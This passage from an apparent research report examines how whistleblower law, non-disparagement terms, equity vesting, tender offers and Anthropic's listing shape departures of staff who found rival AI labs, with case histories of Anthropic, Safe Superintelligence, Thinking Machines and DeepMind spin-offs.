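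| Section 43J of the UK Employment Rights Act | Several kinds of wrongdoing and danger | The employer and regulators, and sometimes the public | Opinions, most lawful projects and public statements made for personal gain |

California's SB 1300 banned employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts at work in exchange for a job, raise or bonus. The Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, extended that law to agreements that people sign when they leave. It helps someone who wants to talk publicly about discrimination, but many decisions that alarm safety researchers are legal, so the act doesn't cover them.

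SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers some of those decisions. It forbids large developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers, meaning those that involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a serious problem while working on a product may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

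California's SB 53 requires large labs to publish their safety plans and forbids them to make false statements about how they follow those plans. A former employee who reasonably believes that her lab broke these rules could argue that the violation was unlawful conduct and that the state's Silenced No More Act lets her discuss it with anyone. She would still have to protect the lab's trade secrets, and a judge might decide that the act was meant only for mistreatment of staff.

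SB 53 might not last in its present form. A draft federal bill published in June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

US securities law can apply to private labs as well as listed ones, because both sell shares. A researcher could tell the SEC if her lab had lied to investors about its safety testing. But if the lab had described its risks honestly and gone ahead anyway, she would have nothing to report under that law.

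US labour law gives ordinary employees more freedom to speak in public. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer had broken the law merely by offering staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's position on such agreements shifts as new administrations appoint new members. The law doesn't protect supervisors and managers, who are among the people most likely to lead colleagues out to found a rival lab.

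It also has limits for everyone else. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. A researcher who publicly calls her lab's model dangerous, without connecting the criticism to working conditions, could lose her case for the same reason.

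The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that lobbying over the defence bill was still going on in October.

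The act would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the lab has broken no law. Federal law already uses that standard for government employees. The act would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, and the amendment would cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but see gaps in it.

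Even under a strong law, it can be hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. In one reported case, an OpenAI safety executive lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and colleagues who see such a dispute may decide to keep quiet.

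### Reporting a danger and explaining a new lab

Most whistleblower laws protect people when they report a danger so that an authority will act on it, but not when they use the same facts to persuade recruits, investors and customers to choose their new company.

If a safety researcher in San Francisco thinks her lab is about to release a model that could help people make biological weapons, SB 53 lets her tell the attorney general, whatever her contract says. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she resigns to found a competitor and repeats those facts to an investor. If she only says that the lab's leaders care too much about revenue, she reveals no secret, but a valid non-disparagement clause could still cover the remark.

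A founder might argue that section 16600, the California law that voids non-competes, also voids a promise that stops her from explaining how her business differs from a competitor's. Judges have mainly applied that law to promises about where people may work and whom they may recruit, so she couldn't rely on that argument.

British law is broader in one respect. Section 43J voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which in some cases can be made to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A moral objection to a lawful military contract would usually not be enough.

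She normally has to meet further conditions to go public. She may have to show that she had already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or that she reasonably feared retaliation if she did. She also must not be acting for personal gain. Her old employer would have an obvious argument that she is if she makes the disclosure as a founder raising money for a rival.

Founders can reduce the problem by reporting the danger to a regulator first, then describing the new lab to investors without mentioning the old one. That protects them legally but doesn't give recruits the full reason for the split. Founders with enough bargaining power can instead ask the old lab for a written release before they go, or at least an agreed statement about why they left.

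## How do vesting and share sales hold staff or free them to leave?

Staff who resign from a lab lose their unvested shares, which gives them a reason to stay, and a rising share price makes the loss bigger. Tender offers and stock-market listings mostly free staff to leave, because they turn vested shares into money to live on while starting something new. Studies of other industries suggest that vesting delays many departures without preventing them, and that more people leave for start-ups after their employer goes public.

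### A standard grant

Start-ups usually grant shares that vest over four years with a one-year cliff, so someone who leaves before the first anniversary gets none of them. A quarter of the grant vests on that anniversary, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025), and the rest typically vests monthly or quarterly.

The company normally fixes the number of shares on the day of the grant, so the amount a person gives up by leaving depends on how the share price changes afterwards. For example, a hypothetical researcher receives shares worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years. The share price then triples, making the grant worth $24 million. If she resigns after two years, she keeps $12 million in vested shares and gives up $12 million in unvested ones. At the original price, she would have given up $4 million. The price rise therefore adds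 $8 million to E, the equity she loses by leaving, in the inequality M + C > E + D + L.

If the lab also threatened her vested shares, as OpenAI did until 2024, her stake would double to $24 million.

A rival would have to pay her three times the going rate to make up for what she would lose by leaving. She still expects $6 million a year from her old grant, while a researcher who joins today with an $8 million grant expects $2 million a year. The extra $4 million a year would only compensate her for the growth of the lab she is leaving.

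The table shows what she would keep and lose at different dates, once the price has tripled.

| When she leaves | Vested shares she keeps | Unvested shares she loses |
|---|---|---|
| After six months, with a one-year cliff | $0 | $24 million |
| After six months, with no cliff | $3 million | $21 million |
| After one year | $6 million | $18 million |
| After two years | $12 million | $12 million |
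| After three years | $18 million | $6 million |
| After four years | $24 million | $0 |

A single grant therefore gives staff less reason to stay as time passes. Many companies respond by making further grants, known as refreshers. Suppose a lab gives an engineer a new $4 million grant every year, each vesting evenly over four years, and the share price stays the same. From the fourth year on, the engineer would forfeit between $6 million and $10 million in unvested shares by leaving at any time.

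### Vested shares without a buyer

Staff own their vested shares, but at a private company they may have no way to sell them. A researcher with $12 million in vested shares and $100,000 in the bank can't easily go a year without a salary. If she could sell the shares, she could support herself for decades, even if her new lab failed. She would forfeit the same unvested shares by leaving either way, but she could bear the loss much more easily if she had sold her vested ones.

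Stock options can make leaving more expensive still. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and many companies give people only 90 days after they leave to use it. Someone with vested options to buy $5 million of shares for $1 million has to pay the $1 million within 90 days and may also owe tax on the $4 million gain. If they can't raise the money, they lose options they had already earned. Some companies allow several years instead, which largely removes the problem.

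Private companies also use restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. These often require both a period of employment and an event such as a listing or sale of the company. An employee who has completed the period can usually leave and keep the units, but receives nothing until the event happens.

The longer a company stays private, the more tax and cash problems options and stock units cause for its staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Frontier labs reached very high valuations while still private, so many of their employees held valuable equity but had little cash.

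### Shorter cliffs and retention awards

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change in the summer (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company wanted new employees to take risks (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*). Without a cliff, new employees no longer had to worry that OpenAI would dismiss them before any of their shares had vested.

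Competition for staff probably mattered more. Walker, who studies pay data at Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, argued that OpenAI must see failing to hire a top recruit as a bigger risk than someone leaving after six months with a lot of money. He expected most start-ups to keep the vesting cliff.

Abolishing the cliff probably leads to few new labs, because people in their first year rarely have the reputation or the close colleagues needed to found one. But it helps people who soon find that a lab is not what they expected. OpenAI's AI ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026 after less than a year, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Under a twelve-month cliff, anyone who leaves that early forfeits their whole grant. Abolishing it also makes it safer for recruits to raise objections at work, because they no longer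 lose all the equity they have earned if they are dismissed.

OpenAI instead gave staff whom competitors wanted to hire more financial reason to stay. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the company was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards, paid out over two years. The largest were worth millions of dollars. Such an award works like a short vesting schedule. A researcher due $2 million in eight equal quarterly payments would give up $1 million by leaving after a year.

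These awards came on top of ordinary equity. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to Nusca.

### Tender offers

OpenAI has let staff sell more and more of their shares. It arranged sales of $1.5 billion in late 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. Some employees also find buyers on their own, according to 金融界.

The terms of a share sale can give people a reason to stay until it happens. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, each participant could offer up to $10 million in vested stock. Fortune reported that current employees took priority over former ones if participants offered more stock than the buyer wanted. This fell short of OpenAI's promise, made six months earlier, to let both groups take part equally. A researcher who planned to resign that autumn had a good reason to wait until January.

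More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled the limit to $30 million per person, and about 75 people sold the full amount, receiving roughly $2.25 billion, or about a third of the sale's total. Each of them could afford to work without pay for years or invest in a friend's company.

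Recent recruits couldn't sell, because OpenAI required staff to have held their shares for at least two years. If the two years ran from the day the shares vested, the researcher in the earlier example could not yet have sold any of her $12 million.

OpenAI authorised share sales of up to $10.3 billion, but staff sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Barchart. Those who kept shares they could have sold may have expected the price to rise. The company's valuation did rise from $500 billion to $852 billion by March 2026, though part of the increase was new money from investors. Keeping vested shares doesn't oblige anyone to stay in their job, so the unsold third is not evidence that OpenAI was keeping staff from leaving.

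Anthropic planned its own employee share sale in early 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but the final sale was smaller. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that some staff expected a better price after a listing. They were right, since the November listing valued the company at more than $1 trillion.

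Some people leave as soon as they have sold their shares. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li did this, though he was leaving to join OpenAI, not to found a lab.

A tender offer can also persuade people to stay. Without one, an engineer who needs money for a house might move to Google or Meta, whose shares are publicly traded. Companies presumably don't arrange these sales to help staff leave, and for ordinary employees the encouragement to stay may well be the larger effect. The few who already want to found a company are the most likely to use the money to leave.

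### Anthropic's listing

A listing gives shareholders a permanent market, so they no longer depend on the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion in total, or about $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits.

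Most of this equity isn't cash yet. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. It usually lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic chose a staged lock-up that frees some shares much earlier and others much later. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the following dates from the prospectus.

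| Date | Shares that leave the lock-up | Who can sell |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | Holders of locked-up shares |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million | Holders of locked-up shares |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million | Holders of locked-up shares |
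| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million | Holders of locked-up shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | Holders of locked-up shares |

Further releases follow over the next year. On the first day, staff and the others in their group could sell at most 10% of their combined locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Even so, 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83, nearly four times what staff sold in OpenAI's August buyback. Outsiders don't know how many of those shares people sold.

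By early February, only about a tenth of the 15.5 billion locked-up shares will be free to sell. But a lock-up restricts former and current employees alike, so nobody has to stay in their job to sell when it ends. A founder who needs a few hundred thousand dollars to live on can leave now, but one who wants to put $50 million into a new lab may have to wait.

Unlike most founders of car and chip companies, Anthropic's employees could pool their own money to finance a rival. One per cent of $232 billion is about $2.3 billion, more than Thinking Machines Lab raised in its first months. That would be enough to start a lab, but not to train frontier models for years.

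The listing affects unvested shares differently, because they now have a public price. Staff can see what they would lose by resigning, and that amount changes every day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day. Someone with 100,000 unvested shares would have lost $11.2 million by resigning at the opening price and $8.8 million at the next day's close.

Staff gained wealth but not much control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An independent trust elects most of the board. Employees receive another class of stock, which lets them vote only on certain matters. Dissenters therefore can't use their shares to outvote the founders, and in Klepper and Thompson's model this makes dissenters more likely to leave.

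On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how the new wealth would affect the company's staff. It is too early to tell. Departures in the first two weeks would be weak evidence, because anyone who wants to sell a large holding has a reason to plan around the later release dates, and many people still have unvested shares to wait for. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit over safety in September, two months before the listing, and spoke at a protest outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading.

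### Losing shares for competing

Under ordinary vesting, a researcher who resigns to teach loses the same unvested shares as one who founds a rival. A forfeiture-for-competition clause penalizes only the one who competes. In the example of the $8 million grant, such a clause could take $12 million in vested shares from the researcher who founds a rival but let the one who teaches keep hers.

Delaware enforces these clauses, and many American technology companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations. *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024) concerned six former partners' deferred pay, which the partnership agreement let the financial firm withhold from anyone who competed within four years of leaving. A lower court found the term unreasonable and refused to enforce it. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should enforce such a term like any other contract.

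The court distinguished the forfeiture clause from a non-compete, which can force a person out of work. The former partners could work wherever they liked if they gave up the money. Delaware judges still ask whether a non-compete is reasonable, so a forfeiture clause is safer for an employer.

*Cantor* concerned a partnership, whose members tend to be wealthy and well advised. In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, decided that December, the same court said the reasoning in *Cantor* was not limited to partnerships and extended the rule to employees. Rutledge had managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, and received restricted stock units. When he left for a competitor, LKQ demanded the proceeds of shares he had already sold. A plant manager has much less bargaining power than a partner in a financial firm, so the argument that he freely agreed to the terms is weaker.

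The California Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965). Muggill had retired with a company pension, and the company stopped paying it when he went to work for a competitor. The court held that the pension term allowing this was void under section 16600, the law that voids non-competes. The threat of losing a pension restrains a person from competing even without a court order.

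A Californian researcher may hold shares under an agreement that selects Delaware law. If the agreement was a condition of her job, she can normally reject that choice under section 925 of the California Labor Code, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it. In *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), a Delaware judge applied Delaware law to a Californian executive's non-compete because the executive's lawyer had helped negotiate the agreement. A star researcher who uses a lawyer to get better terms on her shares therefore has reason to have the lawyer remove any clause about competing too.

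Rich backers can compensate a founder who loses $12 million under a forfeiture clause, but they are less likely to do the same for twenty engineers. The clause may therefore deter the engineers from leaving without deterring the founder.

California also generally bans "stay or pay" terms, under which workers owe their employer money, such as the cost of their training, if they quit. The ban, Assembly Bill 692, applies to contracts signed since 1 January 2026. An employer that breaks the law owes each worker their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater.

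AB 692 makes an exception for signing bonuses. An employer may reclaim part of one if the worker resigns within two years, but the amount must fall in proportion to the time served, and the employer can't charge interest. The employer must also offer to pay the bonus at the end of the period instead, so that the worker risks no debt. A recruit who receives $1 million and leaves after 18 months of a two-year period would owe $250,000.

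The exception covers only payments at the start of a job. If a lab's contract gives a current employee a $2 million retention award and requires her to repay part of it when she resigns, the contract is probably void. The lab can lawfully promise her $250,000 for each quarter she stays. She loses the same amount by leaving early under either contract, but under the second she doesn't have to repay money she may already have spent or paid tax on. AB 692 also doesn't affect ordinary vesting, because someone who loses unvested shares doesn't owe the company anything.

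### Studies of equity and departures

An accounting change in the mid-2000s provides some of the best evidence that unvested equity keeps people from leaving. A new American rule, FAS 123-R, required companies to record the cost of unvested stock options as an expense, and many avoided this by letting the options vest immediately. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 firms that did so. Chief executives at these firms could keep 33% more of their options if they left, and their rate of voluntary departure rose from 5% to 21%.

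The date the rule took effect depended on when each company's financial year ended, which makes it less likely that something else, such as a boom in hiring, caused all the departures. But chief executives hold far more equity than most staff, and some of those who left may have retired. The study also didn't measure how many of them founded a company.

Ordinary employees also respond to vesting dates. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that the rate at which option holders quit rose by 88% to 239% shortly after their options vested. If 1% of them normally quit in a given month, 1.9% to 3.4% would do so just after vesting. Only voluntary departures rose, and they rose more among people with more valuable options. The paper estimates that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months.

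*The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found a longer delay. Staff turnover fell after companies made large option grants to employees in general, then rose in the third year after the grant. The rise was as large as the earlier falls combined. For example, a company that would normally lose ten people a year might lose eight a year for three years and sixteen in the fourth, for the same total of forty.

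According to the 2018 research summary *The Option to Quit*, unvested options are worth more when the stock market is strong. Other employers also tend to be hiring then, so staff have more reason to stay just as they get better offers. AI labs are an extreme case, because the boom that attracts investors to a new lab also raises the value of the shares its founders would have to give up to start it.

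The two studies of ordinary employees suggest that a single grant postpones departures more than it prevents them. Refresher grants could postpone them repeatedly. A postponed split may never happen, because investors can lose interest, the disagreement can fade, or a competitor can carry out the idea first. A delay of a few months matters more in AI than in most industries.

Unlike these three studies, *Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) covers new companies, using American census records that link workers to their employers. Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so the paper compares only companies that had filed to go public. Some withdrew, often because the stock market fell soon after they filed. A fall in the market affects whether a company goes public but has little to do with how much its staff want to leave.

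After a company listed successfully, more of its employees left for start-ups, while departures to established companies didn't change. The researchers think employees with shares became wealthier, so they could more easily accept the risk of a start-up or fund one. The researchers counted people who joined start-ups as well as those who founded them, but a new lab needs both founders and staff.

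A listing may therefore help new labs more than a higher rate of job changes would, since most people who change jobs join an existing employer. It may also help groups leave together. Five colleagues who joined a lab in different years have different vesting dates, so at any time at least one of them is probably waiting for a large block of shares. But when a lock-up ends, all five can start selling the shares they already own on the same date.

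## Under what terms did the founders of today's spin-off labs leave?

Almost no founders of today's spin-off labs have published the terms on which they left their old employers, though court testimony, company registers and interviews reveal a few of those terms. For the labs that did get started, money, computing power and staff look like bigger obstacles than contracts, partly because groups that gave up over their contracts never started a lab and so are missing from the comparison.

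The table compares seven labs and leaves out start-ups that don't compete with AI labs, even if their founders came from one. One such start-up is Warp Sciences, for which Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, raised $215 million. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as an automated laboratory for drug chemistry.

| Lab | Parent | Founding group | Main stated reason | Place and law | Resignation to launch | First known funding |
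|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 7 or 8 founders; at least 11 people from OpenAI | Safety | San Francisco; non-competes void | 5 months | $124 million, May 2021 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | 3 founders, 2 of them from OpenAI | Research direction, with safety as the goal | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv; non-competes void in California | 5 weeks | $1 billion, September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | About 30 staff at launch, many from OpenAI | Research direction and opportunity | San Francisco; non-competes void | Nearly 5 months | $2 billion, July 2025 |
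| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | 1 founder; 4 more people from DeepMind by September 2026 | Research direction | London; reasonable non-competes enforceable | Weeks, but the date of notice is unknown | $1.1 billion, April 2026 |
| Inherent | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | London; reasonable non-competes enforceable | Unknown | $50 million, by August 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Google | 4 founders | Opportunity: faster scientific research | Unknown | Unknown | $1.2 billion, December 2026 |
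| Mirendil | Anthropic | 2 founders | Opportunity: selling AI that improves AI | Unknown | Unknown | $200 million, June 2026 |

### Who left OpenAI to found Anthropic

Anthropic's founding is the clearest split over safety, but accounts differ on how many people took part. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) counted Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others from OpenAI. The forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* names ten people who left that winter and ended up at Anthropic, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish.

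Anthropic's listing documents name seven founders. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). Ben Mann is not among them, although the company told Dina that it was still fair to call him a cofounder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

Amodei and six colleagues celebrated their last day at OpenAI together on a video call and held some of their first meetings in Daniela's backyard (Singh, *Anthropic*, 2026). Others followed separately. Nicholas Joseph left OpenAI in January 2021 and Amanda Askell in February, according to their LinkedIn profiles.

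### What the disagreement was about

The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former staff of both companies for an account that To Vima republished. The account describes years of quarrels in which disputes over safety, power and personal credit were hard to separate.

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders briefly discussed selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei thought that selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. The next year he agreed to stay on the condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever weren't in charge. Sam Altman accepted, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job.

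Amodei fought to keep Brockman off OpenAI's language-model project. When Amodei became vice-president of research in 2019, he agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", according to an email from Altman to the board. The promise was informal and applied while he worked there, and such promises give a critic more reason to leave. He left about a year later, although by then he had several other reasons.

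In 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. After a group formed around Amodei late that year, Altman went to his house and asked him to stay. Amodei replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

Sutskever, one of the people whose authority Amodei had wanted to limit, described similar demands in a memo for OpenAI's board. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records Musk's lawyers questioning him about the memo in October 2025. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected this. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair, but he admitted that he didn't know them precisely.

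In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

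Someone who doesn't trust a lab's leaders with a dangerous technology has a safety reason to demand more control, but an ambitious executive would demand it too. The memo is evidence of a real difference in strategy, though Amodei wrote it when he was already leaving and had a reason to justify himself. Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs fits the case reasonably well, because Amodei left after failing to get the influence he wanted.

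The two sides showed little of this in public. OpenAI (2020) said it supported the move, and Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" for years to come. Amodei thanked him and told colleagues they all shared the same goal.

### What the Anthropic group could keep

The founders haven't disclosed how much OpenAI equity they gave up, but the dates allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had no equity to grant before it created its for-profit arm in 2019. A founder who received units in March 2019, vesting evenly over four years, and left in December 2020 would have completed 21 of the 48 months, keeping about 44% of the units and forfeiting 56%. OpenAI may have given early staff faster vesting, in which case they lost less.

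OpenAI says its rule on cancelling the vested units of people who didn't sign a release also dates from 2019, so it could have applied to the group. But Amodei's colleagues were leaving together, and Daniela led the negotiations with their lawyers. They had far more bargaining power than an engineer who left alone and had a week to sign.

Anthropic's founders probably got better terms when they left OpenAI. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit papers, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that Anthropic's leaders likely had mutual non-disparagement agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same guess. If they are right, OpenAI's 2024 release from non-disparagement agreements did not cover the founders, because it excluded mutual ones.

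A non-disparagement promise doesn't seem to restrain Amodei much today. According to the Journal, he has called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and likened it to a tobacco company. Either he isn't bound by such a clause or OpenAI has chosen not to enforce one, at least in public.

At least some founders seem to have kept vested units, since Fortune suggested in 2024 that the Amodeis and Clark might be able to sell OpenAI shares they still held. Their Anthropic shares have more than made up for whatever they lost, since 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They could not have counted on this in 2020. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. The value they placed on their convictions (C) probably mattered more than the money they expected (M) in the inequality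 M + C > E + D + L, though founders have an incentive to remember it that way.

### Money for Anthropic's first models

California law let the group start work at once, so it probably spent the five months between OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's public launch hiring and raising money. Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led the round. The other backers included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

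Several of these investors already worried about AI, so the founders didn't have to criticise OpenAI to explain why a safety-focused lab was needed. A promise not to criticise their former employer would have been a bigger obstacle for a group with an unfamiliar objection and no such circle of donors.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost roughly $5 million in computing, by outside estimates. Anthropic's first round would have paid for about 25 such runs, but the company needed much more to keep up. In 2022, when it had around 40 staff, it raised a further $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic already had the money when his crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year, but a lab that needed it a year later would have had to find another investor.

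### Sutskever and Murati

Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence five weeks later with fellow OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy and investor Daniel Gross. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He described that company's purpose as a new and different kind of research.

Sutskever's testimony is better evidence of his motives than a press release, because a non-disparagement clause can't excuse a witness from answering truthfully. Safety was probably one of those motives. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

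His testimony is also the best record of what a founder can keep after leaving. His OpenAI stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion six months later, while he was running a rival lab. The court record doesn't show whether he forfeited any unvested equity. He also told Musk's lawyers that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, though he wasn't sure. Piper described his non-disparagement agreement as mutual, so he too appears to have negotiated better terms than most staff.

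Outsiders might never have learned the size of this stake without the lawsuit. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to state its size, and he gave the figures only at trial.

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. The following February, she launched Thinking Machines Lab to make AI systems easier to understand and customise. In testimony for the Musk trial, she described Altman as "creating chaos" and sometimes deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Distrust is therefore a plausible motive, but she didn't give it as her reason for founding the lab. The equity she kept and any agreements she signed are unknown.

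### Leaving DeepMind in London

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence because he thinks large language models can't reach superintelligence by recombining what people have already written. He wants AI agents to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

British company records show that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, incorporated Ineffable in November 2025, so the company already existed when Silver became free to join it. Kahn reports that Silver became a director in January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind, and that Rose gave up control of the company's shares a month later.

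Having a friend, Rose, register the company would have saved little time, since registration in Britain usually takes about a day. But it may have let Rose handle the early work while Silver still owed DeepMind his loyalty. It seems that either Silver had no long non-compete after January or DeepMind didn't enforce it. The records don't show when he gave notice, so he may have waited out some or all of his restrictions before January.

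Four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined Ineffable by September, eight months after he left. DeepMind's six- and twelve-month restrictions would produce about that delay, but so would waiting until the company raised $1.1 billion in April, then resigning and serving a few months' notice. Their contracts would show which explanation is right, but they aren't public.

Less is known about the terms under which Inherent's founders left. They came from DeepMind and raised $50 million, according to Four Signals' *London-based Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni and with $50M in seed funding* (2026). Inherent posted the open letter against long non-competes, so its founders evidently see such terms as a problem, but it is unknown whether the terms delayed Inherent itself.

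### When the old employer invests

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the investors in the lab's first $1.2 billion, along with five venture investors and more than 200 individuals. Alphabet didn't lead the round, but its investment makes Discovery Loop a borderline case of a spin-off lab.

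Whatever the four founders signed at Google, Alphabet's investment makes a trade-secret suit or a fight over recruiting much less likely, because an investor has little reason to sue a company it has just funded. A lab can thus waive its contract terms for departures it approves of and enforce them against others. Dean left to speed up science, which doesn't embarrass Google, but a group that left because it thought Google's models were dangerous would be unlikely to get the same treatment.

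People have also started to leave Anthropic to found companies. Two of its researchers left after barely a year and started Mirendil, which raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). If they had ordinary grants, they would have given up about three-quarters of their shares. Anthropic's rising value made those shares expensive to abandon, but Mirendil's investors were offering the founders a large stake in a $1 billion company.

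### The limits each lab faced

The next table lists the known exit terms and the constraint that seems to have mattered most. The last column is a judgement based on incomplete evidence.

| Lab | Equity given up or kept | Promises signed | Constraint that seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amounts unknown; some founders probably kept vested units | Probably mutual non-disparagement; other terms private | Capital and computing power |
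| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever kept a stake later worth $7 billion; any unvested loss unknown | Mutual non-disparagement for Sutskever | Computing power |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Recruits, mainly keeping them |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly contract terms, for the colleagues who followed |
| Inherent | Unknown | Unknown | Capital or contract terms; the evidence can't separate them |
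| Discovery Loop | Unknown | Unknown | None visible so far |
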